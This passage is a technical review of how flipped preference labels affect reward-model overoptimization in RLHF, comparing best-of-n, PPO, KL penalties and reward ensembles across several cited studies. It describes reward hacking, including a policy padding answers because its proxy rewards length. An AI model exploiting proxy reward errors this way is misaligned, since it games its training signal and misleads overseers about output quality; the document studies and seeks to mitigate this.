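E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

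If the gold score and the error both average zero, the expected gold score is the proxy score times a fixed fraction. If the error varies as much as the gold score does, that fraction is one half, so a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, error.

Suppose that the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the effective number of labels, as it often is in simple statistical models. A 25% flip rate would then make it four times as large. If it starts at 0.1 times the variance of the gold score and rises to 0.4 times, the fraction falls from 0.91 to 0.71. The expected gold gain from best-of-n, in standard deviations of the gold score, is then:

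| Variance of the error, relative to the gold score | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect proxy) | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| 0.1 (clean labels) | 3.09 | 3.67 |
| 0.4 (25% flips) | 2.74 | 3.26 |

The flips lower the curve, but it keeps rising with any amount of error because the fraction is always positive. A higher proxy score therefore always means a higher expected gold score, though the increase is smaller than the proxy suggests. But Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall in their experiments, so they concluded that either the errors violated the assumptions or some other effect was involved.

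They think the most likely cause is extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy's errors grow as the policy leaves the range of responses that the proxy trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length without limit, and optimization makes answers far longer than is helpful. This can happen even with perfect labels. Verhoeven and colleagues similarly found, on human data, that reward models relied more on length and compliance for unseen pairs than for pairs they had trained on. Flipped labels may well strengthen such shortcuts, because the proxy can still easily detect a common feature like length when its signal is halved, but may miss the rarer features that mark the exceptions.

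Gao and colleagues interpret regressional error as a lower α in their fitted curves and attribute β mostly to extremal error. On this reading, flips could move the gold-reward peak without causing the decline. In the earlier best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, suppose flips reduce α to 0.85 and leave β unchanged. The peak then moves from 6.25 nats to about 4.5, and its height drops from 1.25 to 0.90. If flips also worsen the errors on unusual responses, β rises and the peak comes even earlier.

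Another possible cause of a decline is heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If these errors are independent of quality, nearly all extremely high proxy scores come from huge errors, and the responses that receive them are no better on average than other responses. The gold score then rises at first and later falls back toward where it started. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the initial model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty allows the best policies to become arbitrarily good. When they measured the tails of actual reward models, the results were consistent with light tails. Uniform flips give no obvious reason to expect heavy tails,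 since they lower the target score gap from infinity to 1.1. Flipped labels are therefore more likely to cause a falling gold score through errors that grow off the training distribution.

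## Does noise make gold reward peak earlier and lower?

Flipped labels very probably lower the gold-reward peak, and with best-of-n they probably also make it come earlier. For PPO, there is too little evidence to tell whether the peak comes earlier. Nobody seems to have published the height and position of the peak at several flip rates, so these conclusions are inferred from final scores, remarks about plotted curves, and theory.

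### A peak can be lower without being earlier

For best-of-n, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, R(d) = d(α − βd), peaks at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²) and a height of α²/(4β). The position depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients, while the height also depends on their size. All the values of α and β in this table are invented:

| α | β | KL at peak (nats) | n at peak | Height of peak | Gold score at n = 12,500 |
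|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.56 | 34 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Suppose the top row describes a proxy trained on clean labels. If flips reduce α to 0.8 and raise β to 0.25, the peak loses about half its height and moves from 6.25 to 2.56 nats, and the best n drops from 1,400 to 34. If flips instead reduce both coefficients by a fifth, as in the bottom row, the peak gets lower but stays at 6.25 nats.

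The last column shows why final scores are a poor substitute for peak heights. In this form, the gold score at distance d is below its peak by β(d − d*)², where d* is the position of the peak. By n = 12,500, the clean proxy in the top row has lost 3% of its peak score, while the one with α = 0.8 and β = 0.25 has lost two thirds. Comparing the two at that point would suggest that noise reduced the achievable gain by 82%, but the second proxy's peak is only 49% lower.

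No one seems to have published a fit of α and β at several flip rates. Gao and colleagues fitted them across proxy sizes and amounts of data, always with error-free labels. Their data-size runs are the nearest substitute, since flipped labels act partly like a loss of data, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend in those runs.

### The single-proxy runs of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues used the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They made the proxies from Pythia models of 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters by replacing the layer that produces words with one that outputs a score, which left 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the policy and the proxies on 10,000 demonstrations. The policy then wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm gold model ranked them.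 They trained each proxy on either the clean or the noisy labels.

Coste and colleagues optimized the policy against each proxy with best-of-n up to n = 12,500 and with 3,000 steps of PPO, or 6,000 for the largest proxy because the policy improved more slowly against it. Their main comparison between clean and noisy labels uses five 44-million-parameter proxies that differ only in their random seeds, and the single-proxy curves are averages over the five. They also ran the 44-million-parameter proxies at a 35% flip rate, with a KL penalty of 0.01 for PPO.

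The single-proxy results appear as curves, with no numbers for the height or position of any peak, but the written remarks cover each flip rate.

Overoptimization was hard to see in best-of-n with clean labels, but some clean proxies did overoptimize. In an appendix comparison of the five clean proxies, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This also counts against Gao and colleagues' guess that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, although the losses differed only slightly and there were only five proxies.

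At a 25% flip rate, the single proxies overoptimized under both methods. With PPO, stopping the decline required a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold score. Coste and colleagues don't say how large a penalty the clean proxies needed, so we can't tell from this result how much of the overoptimization the flips caused.

The remarks on the runs with 35% label noise concern only the ensembles, which still did better than single proxies. They don't cover whether the single-proxy peak was lower or earlier than at 25% noise.

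The ensemble results give a rough idea of how noise affects final scores. At n = 12,500, the ensembles beat the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. If flips did not improve the ensembles, the average single proxy's final score under noise was at most 1.3/1.75, or 74%, of its clean value, a drop of at least a quarter. But a gold score's zero point is arbitrary, so the drop may not be a quarter of the gain over the initial policy. Part of it may also have come after the peak.

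Averaging over seeds also affects the peak. Suppose two proxies both have α = 1, but β is 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other (invented numbers again). Their curves peak at 25 and 2.8 nats, with heights of 2.5 and 0.83. The average of the two curves has β = 0.2 and peaks at 6.25 nats with a height of 1.25, below the average of the two peak heights, 1.67. If flips make the proxies differ more from one another, they can lower the peak of the averaged curve even when the average height of the individual peaks stays the same.

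The spread between seeds doesn't include variation from which labels were flipped, because all five noisy proxies trained on the same flipped labels. Flipping a different random quarter might have caused errors about different features and shifted all five peaks together. Measuring this variation would require repeating the experiment with several independent sets of flips.

Positions along the KL axis of the PPO curves are also hard to interpret. Coste and colleagues estimate the KL divergence as half the average squared log ratio between the optimized and initial policies' probabilities. Unlike a plain average of log ratios, this estimate is never negative, but it is accurate only while the two policies are close. If they apply it to whole responses, a plotted value of 150 means a typical log ratio of about √300, or 17, and the true divergence can't exceed about 17 nats. One can still compare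 their PPO curves with each other, at least roughly, but not with PPO peaks from papers that estimate KL differently.

Coste and colleagues also print sample answers, one of which shows what a policy can produce at the far end of such a curve. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single proxy named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. They conclude that the proxy had learned to reward length regardless of content, but they don't say whether the proxy's labels were clean.

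### A controlled comparison from 2026

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues compared clean and noisy labels using their 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt, using each response once. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons in a single pass and tested them with 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, which takes best-of-n to 8.0 nats.

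The noisy runs used Bradley–Terry sampling instead of uniform flips. This reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on pairs with similar gold scores. The labels were drawn once and kept fixed. For each proxy size, the clean and noisy runs shared the same initial weights, order of comparisons and evaluation responses, so differences between them should come from the labels alone. Because the proxies made only one pass through the data, they couldn't memorize wrong labels by seeing them repeatedly, as Coste and colleagues' proxies could over five epochs.

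They set out to test a theoretical limit on the gold gain. In their model, the gold scores of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy that has M comparisons to learn from and may move K nats from its starting point can then gain at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit combines two bounds. For any positive number t, the gain from moving K nats is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

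The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the gold score of any other response. At best, the policy can pick the relevant response with the highest gold score among those compared. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant, and the highest of that many normally distributed scores is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

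The logarithm makes the gain from extra data very small. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data bound only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

The proof of this upper limit depends only on how many responses appear in the comparisons, so the same formula holds whether the labels are perfect or very noisy. The formula therefore can't be used to work out how much noise lowers gold reward.

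To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues imagine a tournament in which about √(2M) responses are compared once in every possible pair, then ranked by the share of comparisons they win. With 300,000 comparisons, there would be 774 responses, each in 773 comparisons. Clean labels would give the exact ranking. With noisy labels, each win share has a sampling error of at most about 2 percentage points, because it averages 773 labels. As the tournament grows, the gold score of the response with the highest win share approaches that of the true best response. The achievable gain therefore still grows as √(log M), but it takes more comparisons to get near the value for clean labels.

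How many more is unclear. The proof bounds the gold score lost to ranking errors. This bound eventually shrinks to zero, but if the noise scale equals the spread of the gold scores, it stays above one standard deviation until the tournament has more than 10³⁵ responses. The actual loss would be far smaller, but the theorem gives no usable estimate for a real dataset. Each response in the experiments also appears in only one comparison, so the noise can average out only across responses with similar features.

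Aouad and colleagues then fitted a + b√(log M) to the highest mean gold gain that each proxy reached. With best-of-n, R² for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy was 0.992 with clean labels and 0.951 with noisy ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, it was 0.989 with clean labels and 0.963 with noisy ones. They report no noisy runs for the largest proxy. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fits slightly better than √(log M) (R² = 0.954), but the difference is not statistically significant. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits far worse in every setting.

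These numbers show that peaks grow with the amount of data in much the same way under noise. They don't show whether the noisy peaks are lower. Each fit has its own a and b, so a curve at half the height could have the same R². Aouad and colleagues plot best-of-n curves for the smallest proxy, trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons with clean and noisy labels, but don't report the peaks' heights or positions in numbers. Fitting α and β to those curves would give the cleanest available measurement, at least for Bradley–Terry noise. (The "peak" in their fits is the highest value up to n = 8,192, so for a curve that is still rising there, it is just the endpoint.)

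### How much lower?

Under the effective-sample rule, a 25% flip rate leaves the equivalent of a quarter of the labels. With 46,000 comparisons, applying this rule to the limit from Aouad and colleagues lowers the data bound by 6% if p = 1 and by 11% if p = 0.01. If flips only reduced the effective amount of data, they would lower the peak modestly.

Coste and colleagues' final scores dropped more, by at least a quarter. Some of that drop may have come after the peak, as in the invented example. Their proxies are also much smaller than Aouad and colleagues' and could have memorized wrong labels over five epochs of training. Neither effect is part of the theoretical limit, which assumes that the policy makes the best possible use of the comparisons.

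*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, a study by Google researchers, reports the most detailed results by noise rate. The researchers trained a 770-million-parameter policy on summarization and on dialogue, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate proxy reward model. They varied the noise rate from 5% to 50% in steps of 5 percentage points and measured how often an 11-billion-parameter gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the original policy's.

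More noise always lowered this win rate. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered it by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the drop was 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise the trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it lost more than it won.

The effective-sample rule predicts this acceleration. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 10% cuts the effective number of labels by about a third. Raising it from 30% to 40% cuts that number to a quarter, and going from 40% to 45% cuts it to a quarter again. If the gain depends on the logarithm of the effective amount of data, the harm from noise would grow slowly at small flip rates and much faster near 50%. The gain would still be falling fairly slowly at 25%, and 35% would be close to where the decline steepens.

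The researchers tried uniform flips, Bradley–Terry sampling and normally distributed errors added to the gold scores. At equal noise rates, all three did similar harm. This makes it a little easier to compare Coste and colleagues' uniform flips with Aouad and colleagues' Bradley–Terry labels, although this similarity may not hold for methods that optimize against a separate proxy.

These win rates describe policies at the end of training, with a fixed limit on how far they could move. The study didn't measure the gold score during optimization, so a lower win rate could mean a lower peak, a policy further past its peak, or both. At noise rates near 50%, a lower peak is the only plausible explanation, since a policy can't reach a high gold score at any point if its labels contain almost no information. At 25%, either or both explanations are possible.

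Moderate noise seems almost harmless when the reward model is tested on its own. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels in several preference datasets and found that moderate flip rates hardly changed accuracy on held-out pairs or RewardBench. The models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as expected when score gaps shrink, and their calibration improved.

Average accuracy on these test pairs can hide uneven damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that random labels did little harm to accuracy on safety questions but more on reasoning and difficult chat questions. Accuracy on ordinary pairs also misses errors on the rare responses that best-of-n selects. A 25% flip rate could therefore hurt best-of-n more than the slight harm we would expect from accuracy on these test pairs.

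### How much earlier?

The best direct evidence for an earlier peak comes from Dubois and colleagues, who tested best-of-n at four label-flip rates. Their proxies trained on about 10,000 simulated preferences, far fewer than Coste and colleagues used. With no flips, the win rate kept rising as n grew. The lowest flip rate that produced overoptimization was 25%, and across the four rates, overoptimization increased roughly in step with the share of flipped labels. The best n in their setup was about 16, or 1.8 nats, compared with their default of 1,024, or 5.9 nats.

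A separate test compared labels from a single GPT-4 prompt with labels from the 13 simulated annotators, each with and without flips. Neither set of labels produced overoptimization without flips. The flips therefore seem to have moved the peak from beyond the tested range of n to within it. However, the test measured simulated win rate, which counts narrow and large wins equally, so it need not peak at the same n as a gold score.

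Coste and colleagues saw the same pattern in gold scores: overoptimization was hard to observe within 8.4 nats with clean labels but visible with flipped ones. An earlier peak is a much more natural explanation than a steeper decline after an unchanged peak, which is possible in principle but unlikely under Gao and colleagues' fitted form. For the clean proxy in the top row of the table, the decline from the peak to n = 12,500 is 0.03. For that decline to become 0.3 without moving the peak, α and β would both have to be ten times as large, which means flips would have to make the proxy ten times as useful at the start of optimization.

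The theoretical limit gives a rough idea of how far the peak might move. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the policy move about log(pM) nats, because moving further risks overoptimization without raising the limit. If flips reduce the effective number of comparisons to a quarter, this distance shrinks by log 4, or 1.4 nats, and the ideal n for best-of-n also falls to about a quarter. (If the distance grows with log(p√M) instead, as in their tournament, it shrinks by 0.7 nats and n falls by half.) Both shifts are smaller than the invented fall from 6.25 to 2.56 nats, and neither accounts for flips making the proxy's errors worse on unusual responses, which would increase β.

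*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found this kind of error outside language models. The researchers trained reward models for simulated agents on clean and noisy preferences, then measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. The reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the clean one on behavior like that in the training data, but further from it on the behavior that agents reached by optimizing the reward. With noisy labels, adding more preference data appeared to make performance worse, and irrelevant features in the input worsened it further.

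If proxies for language models fail in the same way, noise raises β and moves the peak earlier than the loss of data alone would. The same failure would also explain why accuracy tests show so little damage, since they use responses similar to those in the training data. But agents in simulated environments differ greatly from language models, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for language-model proxies.

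The evidence that noise moves the peak is weaker for PPO. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, smaller proxies raised β alone. If flips did the same, the peak would come much earlier, because it is very sensitive to β, but flips could also change α. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, the KL penalty also restrains the policy more when flips shrink the proxy's scores, which further complicates the comparison. A fair test would rescale the proxies, remove the penalty and repeat the runs at several flip rates.

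## Why might ensembles and conservative objectives help more under noise?

An ensemble is a group of proxy reward models that score the same response and whose scores are combined into one reward. Combining the scores cancels errors that differ between members, and flipped labels seem to make the members differ more. Coste and colleagues measured a larger percentage gain from ensembles with flipped labels than with clean ones. But the difference nearly vanishes when the measure is how often an ensemble's response beats a single proxy's. Ensembles also can't cancel an error that all their members make.

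### Three ways to combine the scores

Write Rᵢ(x, y) for the score that member i of k gives to response y. Mean optimization uses the average score:

R_mean = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ.

Worst-case optimization (WCO) uses the lowest score:

R_WCO = minᵢ Rᵢ.

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) starts from the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

R_UWO = R_mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R_mean)².

The sum term is the variance among the members' scores, and λ sets its weight. Researchers call WCO and UWO conservative because both lower a response's score when the members disagree about it.

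These invented scores show how the rules can differ:

| Response | Five member scores | Mean | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.1 | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.77 | 0.85 |
| B | 1.6, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Four of the five ensemble members score B higher, but the fifth scores A so much higher that mean optimization selects A. Worst-case optimization (WCO) selects B. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) selects A at λ = 0.1 and B at λ = 0.5, switching at about λ = 0.22.

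At λ = 0.5, UWO gives A a score of 0.85, which is lower than any member gave it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that no weighting of the members could justify such a score. They derive all three rules from one formula. An imaginary adversary shifts weight toward the pessimistic members and pays a price τ for each nat by which the new weights diverge from equal ones. The worst the adversary can do is

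−τ log[(1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/τ)].

When τ is very large, the adversary barely moves and the result is close to the mean. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the result equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is UWO with λ = 1/(2τ). For response A with τ = 1, the exact formula gives 1.44, well above UWO's 0.85, because one extreme score makes the distribution far from normal. Response B still scores slightly higher than A.

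Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to the strength of the KL penalty by default, though they allow separate values. Under this default, the penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used would make λ equal to 50. Coste and colleagues got good results with λ at 0.5, so their experiments don't support the default.

UWO also relies on a poor estimate of the variance among ensemble members' scores. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five normally distributed scores, the typical relative error of this estimate is 71%. Some responses therefore escape the penalty only because their five scores happen to be close, and best-of-n with thousands of candidates is likely to select such responses.

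A different weakness of WCO is that the training loss doesn't change if a member adds a constant to its scores for every response to a prompt. If one member's scores on some prompt are all 3 points lower than everyone else's, that member may always have the lowest score, and the other four members then have no effect on WCO. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with an extra loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Coste and colleagues don't describe such a correction. Mean optimization doesn't need one for best-of-n, since adding a constant to every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

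### What the ensembles gained

Coste and colleagues built their main ensembles from the same five 44-million-parameter proxies that they also tested singly. With best-of-n at n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with 25% of the labels flipped. They saw no overoptimization with WCO or UWO in either case, and saw it with mean optimization only when labels were flipped.

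WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization with PPO but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold score. A single proxy with flipped labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, 0.2, which lowered its final gold score. Part of this difference could come from reward scale, since the same penalty restrains a policy more when the scores are closer together. But combining five proxies is unlikely to shrink the spread of scores by close to a factor of 20.

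The main PPO comparison used the penalty that gave each method its best final gold score. With clean labels, this was 0.01 for every method. With flipped labels, it was 0.1 for mean optimization and still 0.01 for the rest. This fits the best-of-n result, in which mean optimization had problems only under noise. However, the single proxies also did best at 0.01 with flipped labels, and one would expect them to need a larger penalty than an average of five. Small differences between runs may have determined which penalty scored best.

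The ensembles kept their advantage at a 35% flip rate under both best-of-n and PPO. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well.

Coste and colleagues also extended PPO to 10,000 steps with flipped labels and a KL penalty of 0.01. They conclude that ensembles remove the need to stop training early, because the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best. This evidence is weaker than it looks. With a KL penalty, the policy eventually reaches a balance between reward and penalty, after which further steps hardly change it. The curve would therefore flatten even if the ensemble still had errors that the policy could exploit by moving further from its starting point.

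Their most direct evidence about noise is the variance among the ensemble members' scores during PPO. With clean labels, the variance started low, rose slightly under UWO and nearly tripled under mean optimization. With flipped labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5 times under mean optimization but only about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. Under mean optimization, the proportional growth was therefore no larger with noise.

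UWO penalizes variance, so low variance under it doesn't by itself mean better responses. The growth in variance under mean optimization is more informative. That objective neither rewards nor penalizes disagreement, so the policy must have moved toward disputed responses because some members scored them highly.

### Shared and individual errors

Suppose each member's score is the gold score plus two errors: c, which is the same for every member, and uᵢ, which belongs to member i alone. If these are independent, the error of the average score has variance

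Var(c) + Var(u)/k,

while the expected variance among the members is

((k − 1)/k) · Var(u).

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use these formulas to separate how much error averaging removes from what disagreement between members shows. Averaging five members removes 80% of the variance from individual errors but none of the variance from shared errors. Disagreement reflects only individual errors, so the members can agree closely on a score that is badly wrong.

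Whether noise makes ensembles more useful depends on which kind of error it adds. In the earlier model with normally distributed errors, the proxy's error variance was 0.1 times the gold score's variance with clean labels and 0.4 times with flips. The table divides these totals between shared and individual error in invented proportions and gives the expected gold gain at n = 1,000, in standard deviations:

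| Labels | Shared error variance | Individual error variance | Single proxy | Mean of five | Gain from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.09 | 3.15 | 1.9% |
| Flipped, added error individual | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.74 | 3.06 | 11.8% |
| Flipped, added error shared | 0.35 | 0.05 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 1.5% |

If the flips add individual error, the ensemble recovers most of what they cost. If they add shared error, it recovers almost nothing and is slightly less useful than with clean labels. (All these gains are far below 30% and 75%, partly because the gold score in this model never falls.)

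The formula also predicts diminishing returns from larger ensembles. A fourth member reduces the individual part from 1/3 to 1/4 of Var(u), and a fifth reduces it to 1/5, an improvement a bit more than half as large. In Coste and colleagues' results, the gains fell off faster. The fourth member helped noticeably, but the fifth hardly helped at all. Which proxy was added at each step could explain some of the difference.

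None of this is yet a reason to prefer the conservative objectives. If the members' errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every response, the average of their scores contains all the information those scores carry about the gold score. The members' disagreement on a response is then due to chance, and penalizing it makes the choice of response worse.

A penalty on disagreement can help when the ensemble members' individual errors are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose two responses both have an average score of 3, the gold score has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the error in the ensemble's average has a variance of 0.1 for one response and 1.0 for the other. Their expected gold scores are then 3/1.1 = 2.7 and 3/2 = 1.5, so the response with the smaller error variance is a much better choice. Disagreement among the members is a noisy indicator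 of which response that is. The growth in variance under mean optimization suggests that disagreement differs between responses and that optimization favors those with more of it.

Coste and colleagues reason that WCO prevents overoptimization as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't overrate the response. This protection is strong when the members' errors are independent. If each of five members independently overrates a response with probability one half, all five do so only 3% of the time. But if a shared error also raises every score by one standard deviation of the individual errors, each member overrates the response 84% of the time, and all five do so 42% of the time.

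### Which errors can differ when the flips are the same?

All five members of a noisy ensemble were trained on the same wrong labels, so any mistake that follows directly from those labels will appear in every member. In the earlier example of a rare feature with only 100 informative pairs, a 25% flip rate gave a 13% chance that most labels would point the wrong way. When that happens, all five members are affected, so averaging doesn't remove the resulting error, and the error doesn't make the members disagree.

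Ensemble members can still make different errors because their random seeds give them different initial output weights and a different order of training pairs. Correct and flipped labels still push the scores in opposite directions late in training, so the final weights depend more on which pairs came last than they would with clean labels. Members may also memorize the same wrong label through different features of the text, and then give wrong scores to different new responses.

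This explanation of the cause is a conjecture, but the variance measurements support the effect. Ensemble members disagreed much more after training on flipped labels, even though the same labels were flipped for all of them. Smaller score gaps alone would have lowered the variance, so the increase is unlikely to be an artifact of scale unless rescaling or memorization had already widened the gaps again.

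A similar distinction appears in theory for simpler models. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) studies regression on random features, which resembles a neural network whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values. It divides the test error into parts due to label noise, initialization and the choice of training examples, plus a bias that remains after averaging over all three. In a similar model, *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) examines the point where the model has just enough capacity to fit every training label. The test error can become infinite there even with clean labels, and label noise makes the problem worse. An interaction between the training sample and the random initialization causes this divergence, and an ensemble can remove it.

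An ensemble can undo some of the harm from label noise even though its members saw the same labels. It is unclear how much this applies to the gold-reward-model experiments, because their proxies started from the same pretrained network and only the small output layer had random weights.

Giving each ensemble member different data would expose more of the error. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, some researchers train each member on a bootstrapped dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the full one. Each member then trains on about 63% of the pairs, so a given wrong label affects only some members. Coste and colleagues used all the data for every member because training on less raises the validation loss. Bootstrapping might still benefit WCO and UWO, which could respond to the extra disagreement between members. It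 would help mean optimization less, since the average would still depend on the same labels, including the wrong ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes measuring uncertainty in human feedback separately from ensemble disagreement. Its method reduces the reward where ensemble members disagree and where annotators' judgments vary widely. Measuring that variation requires several judgments of similar behavior, whereas the noisy gold experiments attach a single label to each pair.

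With human data, shared error cannot be measured from the ensemble members' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. In a gold experiment, the true score is known, so one could put all the scores on a common scale, subtract the gold score from each member's score, and measure how strongly the remaining errors are correlated. Repeating this for proxies trained on clean and flipped labels would show which kind of error the flips add. Coste and colleagues report the variance among members, which measures only the error that members don't share.

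### Do ensembles really gain more under noise?

The increase from 30% to 75% is partly due to a lower baseline under noise. If the average single proxy's final gold score is S with clean labels and f·S with flipped ones, the ensemble adds up to 0.30·S and 0.75·f·S respectively, so its gain in points is larger under noise only if f is above 0.4. By the earlier estimate, f is at most 0.74, so a larger gain is possible, but the percentages don't establish it.

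Percentage gains in gold score depend on where the score's zero lies, which is arbitrary. Suppose an ensemble raises the score from 1.0 to 1.3 with clean labels, a 30% gain, and from 0.5 to 0.875 with flipped ones, a 75% gain. If every gold score were one point higher, these gains would be 15% and 25%. In points, the gain is 0.3 with clean labels and 0.375 with flipped ones, wherever the zero is.

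Measuring at n = 12,500 also favors the ensembles under noise, because the single proxies are past their peak by then. If a single noisy proxy has the earlier invented coefficients α = 0.8 and β = 0.25, and an ensemble lowers β to 0.20, the peak gold score rises from 0.64 to 0.80, a gain of 25%. At n = 12,500, the gold score roughly triples, from 0.21 to 0.64. Someone who used a validation set to choose the best n would see only the 25% gain.

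Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which don't depend on the zero point. For each prompt, they compared the gold score of the ensemble's response with that of each single proxy's response. These are the percentages for the 44-million-parameter proxies, with λ = 0.5 for UWO:

| Method and labels | Mean optimization | WCO | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, clean | 54.9 ± 0.9 | 57.1 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.9 |
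| Best-of-n, 25% flips | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 58.3 ± 0.8 | 58.2 ± 1.0 |
| PPO, clean | 58.1 ± 3.3 | 59.4 ± 3.3 | 60.2 ± 3.4 |
| PPO, 25% flips | 60.2 ± 3.5 | 62.2 ± 2.9 | 63.0 ± 3.1 |

All the win rates are slightly higher under noise. UWO's rises by 1 point for best-of-n, which is about the size of the reported spread, and by 2.8 points for PPO, which is within the spread. The spread is the standard deviation across the five single proxies that the ensemble competed against. It doesn't include variation from training new ensembles or flipping different labels, so the real uncertainty is larger.

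For best-of-n, mean optimization, the only objective that isn't conservative, shows the biggest increase. UWO's lead over it shrinks from 2.3 points with clean labels to 0.4 with flipped ones. Judged by win rate, noise made averaging more useful and left little for the conservative objectives to add. The gold-score curves, however, support the conservative objectives, since only mean optimization overoptimized under noise.

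The average gold score and the win rate can disagree because the win rate doesn't reflect the margin of each win. If WCO and UWO mainly avoid an occasional terrible response, they raise the average gold score considerably but win only a few more comparisons. Coste and colleagues don't report how the margins are distributed, so this explanation is untested.

A rough calculation suggests that the win rates and the percentage gains are compatible. If differences in gold score are normally distributed, win rates of 57.2% without noise and 58.2% with noise correspond to average leads of 0.18 and 0.21 standard deviations. If the spread is also the same in both conditions, UWO's lead in points is about 14% larger with noise. For the percentage gain to rise from 30% to 75%, the single proxies' final score would then have to fall to about 46% of its value without noise. Such a large drop is possible,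 especially after the peak.

Proxy size affected the win rates far more than noise did. With 25% of labels flipped, UWO's best-of-n win rate was 61.3% for 7-million-parameter proxies, 58.2% for 44 million and 73.8% for 1.3 billion. With PPO, mean optimization of the smallest proxies won 50.8% of comparisons, which was no better than a single proxy given the spread.

Ensembles help with and without label noise, and there is suggestive evidence that they help more with it. Noise probably increases their advantage in final gold score, largely because single proxy reward models trained on noisy labels overoptimize within the tested range. The share of prompts on which ensembles win increases only slightly under noise, if at all.

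### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, argue that ensembles can't solve overoptimization because their members share too many errors. They used human preference labels and added no flips, so the only label noise came from the annotators. Their proxy reward models were T5 language models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained five copies with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare finetune ensembles, whose members start from the same pretrained model, with pretrain ensembles, whose members start from different ones. Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles.

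The 25 proxies of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation pairs, but their scores diverged once an optimizer chose the responses. When a 3-billion-parameter proxy picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the pick 2.21 points above its average for a single draw. The improvement was 1.96 points when measured by other proxies from the same pretrained model, and 1.68 points when measured by proxies from other pretrained models.

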